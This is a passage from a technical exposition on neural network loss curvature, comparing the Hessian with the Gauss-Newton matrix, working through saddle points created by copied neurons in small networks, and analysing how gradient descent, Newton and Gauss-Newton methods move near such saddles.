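The lower limit follows from the overlap of two subspaces. The eigenvectors of S with negative eigenvalues span a subspace of dimension neg(S), and the directions in which G has zero curvature form a subspace of dimension p − rank(G). Because both lie in a p-dimensional space, their overlap has dimension at least neg(S) − rank(G). Every nonzero v in the overlap has vᵀHv = vᵀSv < 0. If this holds throughout a k-dimensional subspace, H has at least k negative eigenvalues. With fewer, the subspace would contain a nonzero combination of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are all zero or positive, and that combination would have vᵀHv ≥ 0. H therefore has at least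 neg(S) − rank(G) negative eigenvalues.

The lower limit is useful only when G has low rank. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, point out that each example contributes to G a matrix whose rank is at most that of the output Hessian. With n examples and m outputs, the rank of G is at most nm for squared error. For cross-entropy it is at most n(m − 1), because adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss. For a yes-or-no classifier with one score, each example adds at most one to the rank. Botev and colleagues trained such classifiers on batches of 1,000 examples. Their Gauss-Newton methods led early in training but then lost to well-tuned first-order methods, and they blame the low rank of G for this result.

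*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* computes a Gauss-Newton matrix G from 10,000 images of handwritten digits with 10 outputs each, so the rank of G is at most 100,000. The largest network has 152,970 parameters, so G has zero curvature in at least 52,970 dimensions. For a large language model, the same calculation on the full training set usually guarantees no zero-curvature dimensions, because the model typically trains on more tokens than it has parameters and each token has thousands of outputs.

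The upper limit can be surprisingly strict. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output, each neuron's separate block of S is

[[0, uᵀ], [u, 0]]

where u is the sum of output gradient times input over the examples that activate the neuron, divided by n. Its eigenvalues are ‖u‖, −‖u‖ and zeros, so each neuron contributes at most one negative eigenvalue. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, H has 78,500 eigenvalues, and at most 100 of them are negative, whatever the data and the weights. In the random functions behind the argument that bad critical points are almost all saddles, by contrast, about half the eigenvalues are negative at high loss.

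### At and near a perfect fit

If every output gradient is zero, as at a perfect fit, then S is zero and H equals G. H then has no negative eigenvalue, so a perfect fit is never a strict saddle. For squared error, this already follows from the loss being zero there, which is its minimum. Knowing how much negative curvature is possible near a perfect fit is more useful.

Let β be the largest second derivative of the outputs on any training example along any unit direction. For a network with several outputs, this means the length of the vector of second derivatives. The curvature of S along a unit vector is then at least −β times the average length of the output gradient. For squared error, that average is at most √(2L), so

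λmin(H) ≥ −β√(2L)

A saddle whose lowest eigenvalue is −κ therefore has a loss of at least κ²/(2β²). The two-weight network reaches this bound at the origin, where κ and β are both 1 and the loss is ½. But β depends on the parameters and can grow during training, so a low loss doesn't by itself guarantee weak negative curvature.

Because S is zero at a perfect fit, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* can use G as the exact Hessian at its starting point. It keeps using G after the parameters move away, where S is no longer exactly zero. It rejects any step that raises the loss above a ceiling. By the inequality above, a low ceiling limits the negative curvature that G omits, provided β stays moderate. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* also substitutes G for the Hessian, but only when it compares a network with a trained copy of itself.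 It includes S in the Hessian of the loss on the real labels.

A classifier that makes no errors still doesn't meet the condition, because the output gradient of cross-entropy depends on the probabilities and not just on which category has the highest score. In a two-category problem with one score, the size of the output gradient is 1 − q, where q is the probability of the right category. It is 0.5 when both categories are equally likely and still 0.49 at q = 0.51, where the classification is already correct.

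Suppose the two-weight network's output ab is such a score, and a positive score corresponds to the right category. At (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.25 and q is 0.56, so the classification error is zero. Along (1, 1), G contributes 0.12 to the curvature and S contributes −0.44, so the loss has negative curvature of about −0.31.

Under squared error, a good fit makes S negligible because the errors shrink while the output Hessian stays at the identity. Greater confidence doesn't have this effect under cross-entropy, because the output gradient 1 − q and the output Hessian q(1 − q) shrink together. At q = 0.99 they are 0.01 and 0.0099. If G becomes larger relative to S, the cause has to be the network's derivatives, such as a Jacobian that grows with the weights.

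Even so, a point with no classification errors is not a strict saddle if the network ends in an ordinary linear layer and the loss has no weight penalty. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a number slightly above 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which lowers the loss on every example. The gradient is therefore not zero, so the point isn't a critical point.

### Do H and G coincide in ReLU networks?

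Martens originally concluded that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide for ReLU networks, reasoning that such a network has zero curvature almost everywhere. This is true of the network as a function of its input, or of one layer's weights when the other layers are fixed, but not as a function of all the weights together.

The smallest test is f = w₂·relu(w₁x). Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.1 and the target be 1. The unit is active and its output is 1, so f = 0.1 and the prediction error is −0.9. For squared error, with the weights in the order (w₁, w₂),

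G = [[0.04, 0.2], [0.2, 1]]

S = [[0, −1.8], [−1.8, 0]]

H = [[0.04, −1.6], [−1.6, 1]]

H and G have the same diagonal entries, each of which involves one layer, but differ everywhere else. The eigenvalues of H are about 2.19 and −1.15, so the loss has negative curvature even though the second derivative of ReLU is zero at this point. Martens's later claim, which covers only parameters in the same layer, is the correct one.

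The disagreement is partly about which derivatives "curvature" refers to, since the activation version of S that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh define can be zero where the parameter version isn't. In *Closing the Curvature Gap*, Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern in the two-matrix ReLU network inside a Transformer block (the repeating unit of most language models). Before the normalisation step that follows, the second derivatives are zero within each matrix but not between the two. Their formula for the whole block agrees with automatic differentiation to within about two parts in ten million, although they took the attention terms from automatic differentiation.

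The test network also illustrates a general rule. In a feedforward ReLU network that doesn't reuse weights in different layers, every output is linear in each weight taken separately, except at the kinks. The diagonal entries of S are then zero, so its trace is zero. Since the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, S is indefinite whenever it isn't zero.

With two layers, the positive and negative eigenvalues of S come in pairs of equal size, but this is not necessarily true with more layers. For a chain of three weights with output abc, at a = b = c = 1 and prediction error r, the eigenvalues of S are 2r, −r and −r. An output that is too high (r > 0) gives two negative eigenvalues, while one that is too low by the same amount gives a single negative eigenvalue of twice the size.

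Reusing a weight in different layers breaks the rule. If w₁ and w₂ are the same positive weight w and x is positive, the output is w²x and S is the single number 2rx, which is positive when the output is too high. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh explain that the Hessian for a shared weight is the sum of the entries for all its copies, including those between copies. An entry that pairs two layers therefore ends up on the diagonal. This affects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Convolutional networks reuse weights only within a layer, so their outputs stay linear in each weight and the trace of S stays zero.

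### Curvature one layer at a time

Many second-order optimisers avoid the cost of the full matrix by keeping only its diagonal blocks, one for each layer. Botev and colleagues show what these blocks look like in a feedforward network. They first compute the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs of each layer's units, starting from the output Hessian and working backward. Going back one layer takes two operations:

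1. Multiply the matrix on both sides by the weights and the slopes of the activation functions. This can't create a negative eigenvalue.
2. Add a diagonal matrix whose entries are φ″ times the derivative of the loss with respect to each unit's output.

The recursion for G omits only the second operation. For piecewise linear activations φ″ is zero, so the two recursions give identical results. Each layer's block of H therefore equals its block of G and has no negative eigenvalue. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the output, and it applies only where the derivatives exist.

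In such a network, a method that computes every layer's exact Hessian block will find no negative curvature, even at a saddle. In the test network, the blocks are the numbers 0.04 and 1, while the full Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1.15. Replacing H by G makes no difference to a layer-wise method here, because dropping the blocks between layers has already removed all of S. The same is true of AdaHessian, an optimiser that estimates only the Hessian's diagonal. Botev and colleagues justify the layer-wise approach by noting that the diagonal blocks usually dominate the Hessian, but any negative curvature here depends on the blocks they leave out.

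Comparing the Hessian's blocks can reveal negative curvature. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh divide the size of the block between two layers by the geometric mean of the sizes of the two layers' own blocks. They define this ratio for activations, but the underlying inequality, that the ratio is never above 1 in a positive semidefinite matrix, also holds for parameters. In the test network the ratio is 1.6/0.2 = 8, which proves, without any eigenvalue calculation, that the Hessian has negative curvature.

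Botev and colleagues also conclude that these networks have no strict local maxima at points where the loss is differentiable. They argue that the trace of H is never negative, so its eigenvalues can't all be negative. This argument is incomplete, because the eigenvalues can all be zero at a strict maximum, as they are for −x⁴ − y⁴ at the origin. The conclusion is still correct, because if only one layer's weights change, the loss is convex near any point where it is differentiable, and a convex function has no strict local maximum.

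The loss can bend downward at a ReLU kink even when its second derivative is not negative on either side. For example, with a single weight w and loss ½(relu(w) − 1)², the slope drops from 0 just below w = 0 to −1 just above it.

### Smooth activations, normalisation and attention

With a smooth activation function, φ″ is no longer zero and a single layer can have negative curvature, even with only one weight. If the output is tanh(w) and the target is 0, then G contributes 0.18 and S contributes −0.49 at w = 1, for a total curvature of −0.31.

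GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in Transformers, bends upward for inputs between about −1.4 and 1.4 and downward outside that range. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* studies a version with a parameter β (unrelated to the bound above) that approaches ReLU as β increases. The upward bend has a width of about 1/β and a peak second derivative proportional to β. For large β, the part of S within a layer is therefore close to zero at most points and very large at a few.

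Normalisation has a stronger effect. Suppose a layer's weights w, including any biases, feed directly into a step that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling w then changes nothing, so the loss is the same at cw for every positive c. It follows that the layer's gradient g satisfies wᵀg = 0, and that the gradient at cw is g/c. Differentiating g/c with respect to c at c = 1 gives

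Hw = −g

where H is now the layer's own block. Therefore wᵀHw = −wᵀg = 0. In a positive semidefinite matrix, wᵀHw = 0 is possible only if Hw = 0. So whenever the layer's gradient is not zero, its block has a negative eigenvalue, even if every activation is a ReLU. This ignores the tiny constant that software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

In the Transformer block that Petrov and colleagues analyse, a skip connection adds the layer's input to its output before normalisation, so doubling the weights changes the result. Normalisation still adds a term to every block of S, including the same-layer blocks that would be zero with ReLU alone.

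Self-attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens, brings in another source of curvature. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. A value matrix transforms the vectors that enter the average. A query matrix and a key matrix produce scores for pairs of tokens, and a softmax turns these into the weights. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derive G and S for one such layer with squared error, and repeat the calculation with the softmax removed:

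| Pair of matrices | S with softmax | S without softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| value and value | zero | zero |
| query and query, key and key | generally not zero | zero |
| value and query, value and key | generally not zero | generally not zero |
| query and key | two terms | one term |

The output is linear in the value matrix, so the value block of the tensor part is always zero. Without the softmax, the output is linear in each of the three matrices, as in a ReLU network, and each matrix's own Hessian block is positive semidefinite. The softmax has nonzero second derivatives, which allow negative curvature within the query and key blocks. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that this is why Park and Kim (2022) found more negative eigenvalues in Transformers than in convolutional networks, but they don't test the explanation.

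Without the softmax, S still has a term for queries and keys because the query and key matrices are multiplied together. Replacing their product with a single matrix removes this term, so S depends on how we parameterise a function as well as on the function itself.

S also depends on the attention weights. If each token puts all its attention weight on a single token, the softmax's derivatives are zero, and so is every block of G and S that involves queries or keys. Ormaniec and colleagues varied the scale σ of the token vectors in one transformer block of the language model GPT-2 at initialisation. Their formulas predict that the query block of G grows as σ⁶ and that of S as σ⁵. The query block of the full Hessian grew as σ⁵, which suggests that S was the larger part of that block.

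Proofs alone can't determine how large S is in a trained network. Petrov and colleagues derive upper bounds for every block, but these multiply worst-case norms, so the true curvature can be much smaller. The loss doesn't determine the size of S either. Suppose the two-weight network has weights (1, 1) and two training examples, both with input 1. If both targets are 0.5, both errors are 0.5, and S has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. If the targets are 0.5 and 1.5, the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so S is zero. The loss is 0.125 in both cases, and G is the same.

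## Small networks worked out exactly

Redundancy between neurons is one source of saddles. If we copy a hidden neuron in a network at a critical point, the larger network is also at a critical point, often a saddle. With only a few weights, we can write out G, S and H in full at such a point.

The loss in this section is a sum over the n training examples instead of an average, so all three matrices are n times larger than in the earlier formulas. The letter v now stands for a neuron's incoming weights, including any bias, and p for its output weight.

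### Copying a neuron

A hidden neuron with incoming weights v and output weight p adds pφ(v·x) to the network's output on input x. Suppose we replace it with two neurons that both have incoming weights v and have output weights ζp and (1 − ζ)p, where ζ is any real number. Together they still add pφ(v·x), so the network computes the same function as before.

*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) showed that copying a hidden unit preserves critical points. Each copy's output weight has the same gradient as the original's, and the gradients for the two sets of incoming weights are ζ and 1 − ζ times the original's. If the original gradient is zero, all of these are zero too. Varying ζ therefore gives a line of critical points, all with the same loss.

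Copying a neuron adds columns to the Jacobian without increasing its rank. The columns for the two output weights are identical because both weights multiply the same activation, and the columns for matching incoming weights are multiples of each other. If the neuron has d incoming weights, the copy adds d + 1 parameters and d + 1 directions in which G has zero curvature.

All but one of these directions pull the copies apart. Take any vector u, and move the incoming weights by (1 − ζ)u in the first copy and by −ζu in the second. To first order, the two changes in the output cancel. The second-order changes do not cancel, and the loss changes by about

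½ ζ(1 − ζ) uᵀBu, where B = p Σᵢ rᵢ φ″(v·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

B is the block of S for the original neuron's incoming weights. If ζ(1 − ζ)uᵀBu is negative for some u, the critical point is a strict saddle, and G has zero curvature along the descent direction. The factor ζ(1 − ζ) is positive when 0 < ζ < 1 and negative when ζ < 0 or ζ > 1. So two points on the line can have curvatures of opposite sign even though the network computes the same function at both.

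### The Hessian of two identical neurons

Mizutani and Dreyfus, in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning* (2010), also look at points where the gradient isn't zero. They take a network with two hidden layers and one linear output, and pick two neurons in the last hidden layer that have the same incoming weights. For the two output weights p₁ and p₂ and the two biases, in that order, the parts of the Hessian are

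G = [[a, a, b₁, b₂], [a, a, b₁, b₂], [b₁, b₁, c₁₁, c₁₂], [b₂, b₂, c₁₂, c₂₂]]

S = [[0, 0, e, 0], [0, 0, 0, e], [e, 0, d₁, 0], [0, e, 0, d₂]]

The entries of G are sums of products of first derivatives. Those of S depend on the prediction errors:

e = Σᵢ rᵢφ′ᵢ, d₁ = p₁D, d₂ = p₂D, where D = Σᵢ rᵢφ″ᵢ

Their first theorem is that the Hessian is indefinite whenever e is not zero. The proof needs only two directions. One shifts output weight from the second neuron to the first, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and the other raises the first bias while lowering the second, (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. The Hessian restricted to these two directions is

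[[0, e], [e, τ]]

for some number τ. Its determinant is −e², so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the full Hessian must then have at least one of each. In terms of the network, shifting output weight alone does nothing because the neurons are identical. Once their biases differ slightly, the same shift changes the loss at a rate proportional to e, and one of the two ways of shifting it lowers the loss.

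If p₁ = p₂ = p, G is zero in both directions and τ = d = pD. The two eigenvalues are then ½(d ± √(d² + 4e²)), and both come entirely from S.

The gradient with respect to the two biases is p₁e and p₂e, so a nonzero e usually means that the network is still on a slope. With equal output weights, there are two ways for this part of the gradient to vanish:

- If p = 0 and e is not zero, the eigenvalues above are e and −e. A critical point of this kind is always a saddle.
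- If e = 0 and p is not zero, S is diagonal with entries d. The point is a saddle if d is negative.

If d is positive, Mizutani and Dreyfus change how the neurons share their total output weight without changing the function or the loss. They prove that if D is not zero, some choice of ζ makes a diagonal entry of the Hessian negative, which is enough to make the point a saddle.

They illustrate this with a logistic neuron fitted to four points, with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and targets 0, 1, 0 and 1. The loss is lowest, at 0.41, near p = 1.02 and v = 0.36, where both Hessian eigenvalues are positive. After an equal split into two neurons, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but after a split with ζ = −1.5 its lowest eigenvalue is −0.23. Even with the equal split, a small change to the shared incoming weight makes the Hessian indefinite, because e is no longer zero. Since the equal split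 is a local minimum here, negative curvature where the gradient isn't zero doesn't prove that there is a saddle nearby.

### Two exponentials and five data points

Another of their examples is small enough to check by hand. The network has two hidden neurons with exponential activations and no biases:

f(x) = p₁e^(v₁x) + p₂e^(v₂x)

The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the targets are 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3. With a single neuron, the best fit is p = 2 and v = 0, which outputs 2 everywhere. The prediction errors are −1, 1, 0, 1 and −1, so the loss, which is half the sum of their squares, is 2. This point is a strict minimum of the one-neuron network's loss because the Hessian's eigenvalues, 5 and 28, are both positive.

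Now split the neuron equally, so that p₁ = p₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0. The derivative of the output with respect to either hidden weight is x, and the squares of the inputs add up to 10. The second derivative with respect to either one is x², and the sum of error times x² is −4 + 1 + 0 + 1 − 4 = −6. There is no joint second derivative, because the weights belong to different neurons. For the two hidden weights, then,

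G = [[10, 10], [10, 10]]

S = [[−6, 0], [0, −6]]

H = [[4, 10], [10, 4]]

H has eigenvalue 14 in the direction (1, 1), where the hidden weights increase together, and −6 in the direction (1, −1), where one increases and the other decreases. The output weights add eigenvalues of 10 and 0, with the zero eigenvalue in the direction along which ζ varies. The negative eigenvalue makes the point a strict saddle, even though both diagonal entries of H are positive.

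Setting v₁ = δ and v₂ = −δ lowers the loss. The output becomes e^(δx) + e^(−δx), which is about 2 + δ²x². This curve is higher at the ends than in the middle, like the targets, and the loss is about 2 − 6δ². The exact loss is 1.94 at δ = 0.1 and 1.46 at δ = 0.4. Changing the output weights too can lower the loss further, for example to 0.77 with hidden weights of 1 and −1 and both output weights at about 0.41.

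G has eigenvalues 20 and 0 for the hidden weights, and the zero eigenvalue is in the direction (1, −1). The Gauss-Newton model's loss therefore stays at exactly 2 in this direction, while the true loss falls.

Mizutani and Dreyfus also use a second set of targets, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1, which are high near the middle and low at the ends. The best single neuron is the same, and so is its loss. Only the signs of the errors change, and with them the sign of S:

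| | Targets 3, 1, 2, 1, 3 | Targets 1, 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G for the hidden weights, equal split | 10 in every entry | 10 in every entry |
| S for the hidden weights, equal split | −6 times the identity | 6 times the identity |
| Eigenvalues of H for the hidden weights | 14 and −6 | 26 and 6 |
| Critical point if ζ is between 0 and 1 | strict saddle | minimum |
| Critical point if ζ is below 0 or above 1 | minimum | strict saddle |

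With the second set of targets, pulling the neurons apart raises the output at the ends, where it is already too high, so the loss increases. At the equal split, the two problems have the same parameters, loss, gradient and G, but one point is a saddle and the other is a minimum, so no test that uses only these quantities can distinguish them.

### Which copies are saddles

The last two rows of the table follow from a theorem that Fukumizu and Amari proved for splitting one neuron in two, in a network with one hidden layer and one output. They assume the smaller network is at a minimum with a positive definite Hessian. If B is positive definite, the points with ζ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the other points on the line are saddles. If B is negative definite, the minima lie outside that range, and the points from 0 to 1 are saddles. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, every point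 on the line is a saddle.

They checked one predicted minimum numerically. They fitted a logistic neuron to 100 noisy points, found that B was 1.91, and split the neuron equally. The loss was higher at every one of a million random points nearby. In a second experiment, with three tanh neurons and two inputs, they started training close to a predicted minimum, updating the weights after each example. The error barely changed until about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply.

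Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend this to any number of copies. They call B the "inner Hessian". Their network has one hidden layer, one output, squared error and an activation function with continuous second derivatives, which leaves out ReLU. The smaller network must be at a local minimum with nonzero loss, but its Hessian doesn't have to be positive definite. The copies receive shares ζ₁, ζ₂, … of the output weight, which add up to 1:

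| Inner Hessian B | Local minimum | Saddle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive definite | every share is positive | otherwise |
| Negative definite | one share is positive and all others are negative | otherwise |
| Both positive and negative eigenvalues | never | always |

If we change each copy's incoming weights by uⱼ, with Σ ζⱼuⱼ = 0, the output doesn't change to first order, and the loss changes by about ½ Σ ζⱼ uⱼᵀBuⱼ. Suppose B is negative definite and two of the shares are positive. Moving just those two copies in opposite directions makes both terms negative, so the loss falls. With only one positive share, the loss can't fall this way, because moving that copy requires moving others, and their negative shares contribute a larger positive amount. For the exponential network with targets 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, three copies with equal shares are therefore at a saddle, while shares of 3, −1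 and −1 give a minimum. Shares of 1, 1 and −1 give a saddle with either set of targets.

If B is nonzero but has zero eigenvalues, any set of shares that the table doesn't list under either kind of minimum still gives a saddle. If B is zero, the result depends on how small changes to the neuron's incoming weights affect its activations. If arbitrarily small changes can make the activations correlate with the prediction errors, at least one choice of shares gives a saddle. If small changes leave the activations on the training set unchanged, every choice gives a minimum. Ding and colleagues leave open the cases that fit neither description. They also prove that copying a neuron at a saddle gives another saddle, whatever the shares.

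Mizutani and Dreyfus showed that a suitable ζ produces a saddle but made no claims about minima. The 2026 classification, which doesn't cite them, covers nearly every choice of shares. Mizutani and Dreyfus's results are still broader in that they allow a second hidden layer and their theorem about e holds away from critical points.

Networks with several outputs have more saddles of this kind. Each neuron has a vector of output weights, and each output k has its own version of e, Σᵢ cᵢₖ φ′(v·xᵢ)xᵢ, where c is the output gradient. At a critical point, the sum of these vectors, weighted by the neuron's output weights, must be zero. With one output and a nonzero output weight, this makes e zero, but with several outputs the vectors can be nonzero and still cancel. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*,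 collect these vectors in a matrix F. The Hessian has a zero block for moving output weight between copies, and F links that block to the incoming weights. A symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal and a nonzero entry elsewhere in the same row has a negative eigenvalue, so if F isn't zero, the point is a saddle even if B is positive definite.

For ReLU, φ″ is zero away from the kink, so B is zero there too and only F can produce negative curvature. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that if F is not zero and no training input lies at the copied neuron's kink, copying a neuron at a minimum gives a saddle. With a single output, F is also zero. Small changes to the copies then have the same effect on the training outputs as a small change to the original neuron, so copying at a minimum gives another minimum.

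### Saddles that the Hessian also misses

In some small networks, G is no worse than the exact Hessian at detecting a saddle, because S vanishes in the directions that lead down. One example is the exponential network with targets 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3 at the end of the range of ζ, where the first neuron is unchanged, with p₁ = 2, and the added second neuron has p₂ = 0. H has eigenvalues 28 and 0 for the hidden weights and 10 and 0 for the output weights, so there is no negative curvature. Fukumizu and Amari prove that such end points are still saddles. If we move a small amount ε of output weight to the new neuron and change its hidden weight to s, the loss changes by about −3εs². This term is cubic, so the second derivatives at the end point don't include it.

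Mizutani and Dreyfus conjecture that adding a neuron to a network at a minimum with nonzero loss makes a lower loss possible. In their proof sketch, the new neuron is a copy of an existing one, with zero output weight. The copy puts a zero on the diagonal of the Hessian, so they conclude that the Hessian is indefinite. That follows only if the same row has a nonzero entry, and in the exponential network the whole row is zero. They acknowledge that the proof is incomplete. The conjecture still holds for that network, but the loss decreases only at third order.

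Their XOR example is even flatter. XOR is the function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden neurons, a logistic function at every neuron including the output, and nine weights. When all the weights are zero, it outputs ½ for all four input pairs. The targets are 0 and 1, so every error is ½ or −½ and the fit is poor. But the errors add up to zero, and they still do when we multiply each one by its first or second input, so all their contributions to S cancel. The Hessian therefore equals G, which has one positive eigenvalue, 0.375, and eight zero eigenvalues. The origin is a saddle, and the lowest-order terms that reduce the loss are of fourth order in the weights.

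In 1989 Blum found a line of similar saddles in the same XOR network, with a loss of 0.5, and mistakenly claimed that they were local minima. S is zero along the line for targets of 0 and 1, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so second derivatives aren't enough to refute the claim. According to Mizutani and Dreyfus, later authors needed higher derivatives to show that the points are saddles.

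Depth has the same effect. Take the chain of three weights again, with output f = abc and target 1. Every first derivative of f is a product of two weights and every second derivative is either zero or a single weight. At the origin, G, S and H are therefore all zero matrices. The loss is

½(abc − 1)² = ½ − abc + ½(abc)²

It falls if all three weights grow together and rises if they all become negative together, so the origin is a degenerate saddle.

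As soon as the weights move away from the origin in the descent direction, H has negative curvature along it, but G doesn't. At (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the curvature along (1, 1, 1) is −0.1995 in H and 0.0003 in G. Every point on the three coordinate axes is a critical point, and all except the origin are strict saddles. At (1, 0, 0), for example, H has eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, while G is zero.

A Hessian block that spans two layers can miss a strict saddle, just as a single layer's block can. Mizutani and Dreyfus give an example with five weights, in which one tanh neuron feeds two others. Both output weights are 1 and the three hidden weights are 0. The 4-by-4 block for the weights into and out of the two later neurons is zero. Negative curvature appears only when we include the first neuron's weight, because S has nonzero entries linking that weight to the next layer's weights.

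### From small networks to large ones

Random initialisation almost never produces two identical neurons, so a large network is unlikely to land exactly on one of these lines. But G can also miss negative curvature when no two neurons are identical. In one problem that Mizutani and Dreyfus take from Gori and Tesi, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have target 1, and (½, ½) has target 0. The output is the difference between two logistic neurons, both with incoming weights (1, 1), whose biases are −1.5 and −0.5. Adding η to each neuron's bias and subtracting 2η from its first weight leaves all three outputs unchanged to first order, so G has zero curvature in this direction. The loss still falls by about 0.14η² for small η, and Mizutani and Dreyfus prove that it keeps falling until η = 1.

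How often such directions occur in a large network depends on B, which depends on the errors that remain after training the smaller network. Fukumizu and Amari say it is difficult to determine when B is definite, because this depends on the target function and the noise in the data. In their experiments with two inputs, B often had eigenvalues of both signs but was sometimes definite. Those networks had only two or three hidden neurons, so we can't use them to estimate how often each case occurs in a network with thousands.

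The sizes of the eigenvalues don't carry over to large networks either. The −6 in the exponential example comes from errors of 1 on four of five data points. All the saddles above also require the smaller network to fit its data imperfectly, and many large networks fit their data almost perfectly.

Adding a penalty on squared weights, as is common in practice, makes the loss vary along the line. The squares of the two output weights add up to p²(ζ² + (1 − ζ)²), which is smallest at ζ = ½. The penalty also adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can cancel weak negative curvature.

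The local calculation doesn't show where a path away from the saddle ends, either. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels that run almost parallel to the lines of copied neurons. Along a channel, the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while the incoming weights of two neurons become equal and their output weights diverge, one towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity.

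## How optimisation methods move near a saddle point

At the exponential network's equal split, the gradient and G are the same whether the point is a saddle or a minimum, so a Gauss-Newton optimiser can't distinguish the two. But whether it gets trapped at a saddle depends on where its steps lead from nearby points, which we can calculate.

### The 2014 argument

Dauphin and colleagues compare optimisers near a saddle whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, where the loss is nearly quadratic. At distance u from the saddle along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope is λu. Gradient descent with learning rate α moves by −αλu, which is towards the saddle if λ is positive and away from it if λ is negative. This is always downhill, but the step is tiny if λ is close to zero. Newton's method divides the slope by λ, so it moves by −u along every eigenvector and goes straight to the saddle.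 Dauphin and colleagues therefore use Newton's method to locate saddles.

Damping the Hessian reverses the attraction to the saddle, but escape can be slow along directions of weak negative curvature. With damping μ, the step becomes −λu/(λ + μ), and μ has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. If a saddle has negative eigenvalues −100 and −1, and μ is 110, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 11 along the first eigenvector but by only 1.009 along the second.

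Dauphin and colleagues next argue that methods ignoring negative curvature cannot escape saddle points, because they ignore the directions they would have to follow. People tend to apply this claim to Gauss-Newton. But in the same paper, they discuss natural gradient descent separately and criticise it less. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix F, so it coincides with Gauss-Newton for the common losses. Near a saddle with strong negative curvature, S can dominate the Hessian, so multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ gives steps of the wrong size. Dauphin and colleagues also cite Rattray and colleagues (1998) and Inoue and colleagues (2003), who argue that natural gradient descent copes well with saddles caused by similar units. In the earlier version of the paper, Pascanu and colleagues conclude that some algorithms may not be stuck near a saddle but still take a suboptimal step.

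Later papers distinguish less clearly between not using negative curvature and not escaping a saddle. *Adaptive norms for deep learning with regularized Newton methods* (Kohler, Adolphs and Lucchi, 2019) states that methods based on G "cannot leverage negative curvature to escape saddles". This is true in the sense that the methods don't use negative curvature, but it doesn't follow that they fail to escape.

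### Linearising the update

All these methods have the form

θ_new = θ − αB(θ)⁻¹g(θ)

where B is the curvature matrix and α the step size. Let θ* be a critical point and u = θ − θ*. Close to θ*, the gradient is about Hu. B also varies with θ, but this variation multiplies a gradient that is zero at θ*, so it only matters at second order. To first order, then,

u_new = (I − αB⁻¹H)u

The matrix in brackets is the update matrix. If all its eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1, the critical point attracts nearby iterates. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1, the distance from the critical point grows along the corresponding direction, and the point repels almost all nearby iterates.

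For Newton's method with α = 1, the update matrix is I − H⁻¹H = 0. The method therefore converges to any critical point with an invertible Hessian when started close enough, whether that point is a minimum, maximum or saddle.

For Gauss-Newton, suppose first that G is invertible. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same as those of the symmetric matrix G^(−½)HG^(−½), and for any vector v,

vᵀG^(−½)HG^(−½)v = wᵀHw, where w = G^(−½)v

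By Sylvester's law of inertia, this matrix has the same number of negative eigenvalues as H. Each negative eigenvalue gives the update matrix I − G⁻¹H an eigenvalue above 1, so a strict saddle repels Gauss-Newton. The proof uses only that G is positive definite, so it also works for G + μI, which is positive definite for any damping μ > 0 even if G is singular. The result also holds for any positive step size.

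Substituting H = G + S gives a simpler formula for the undamped update matrix:

I − G⁻¹H = −G⁻¹S

Gauss-Newton leaves S, the tensor part of the Hessian, out of its curvature matrix, but S still drives the method away from the saddle because the optimiser uses the true gradient, and S affects how that gradient changes from point to point.

The table gives the factor by which one step of each method multiplies the distance from the critical point along an eigenvector of H. The last row assumes that this eigenvector is also an eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue γ. All methods except gradient descent take full steps.

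| Method | Factor if the curvature is λ > 0 | Factor if the curvature is −κ < 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 1 − αλ | 1 + ακ |
| Newton | 0 | 0 |
| Newton with damping μ > κ | μ/(λ + μ) | μ/(μ − κ) |
| Saddle-free Newton | 0 | 2 |
| Newton without the negative directions | 0 | 1 |
| Gauss-Newton with damping μ | 1 − λ/(γ + μ) | 1 + κ/(γ + μ) |

The method in the fifth row actually deletes negative curvature. It computes the Newton step from the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and doesn't move along the others. Its factor in the descent direction is 1, so it neither approaches the saddle in that direction nor leaves it. Dauphin and colleagues' claim is correct for this method but more doubtful for BFGS, one of their two examples. BFGS builds a curvature matrix from successive gradients, and standard versions keep this matrix positive definite, so the step still has a downhill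 component. But the matrix depends on earlier steps, so the linearisation above doesn't apply directly.

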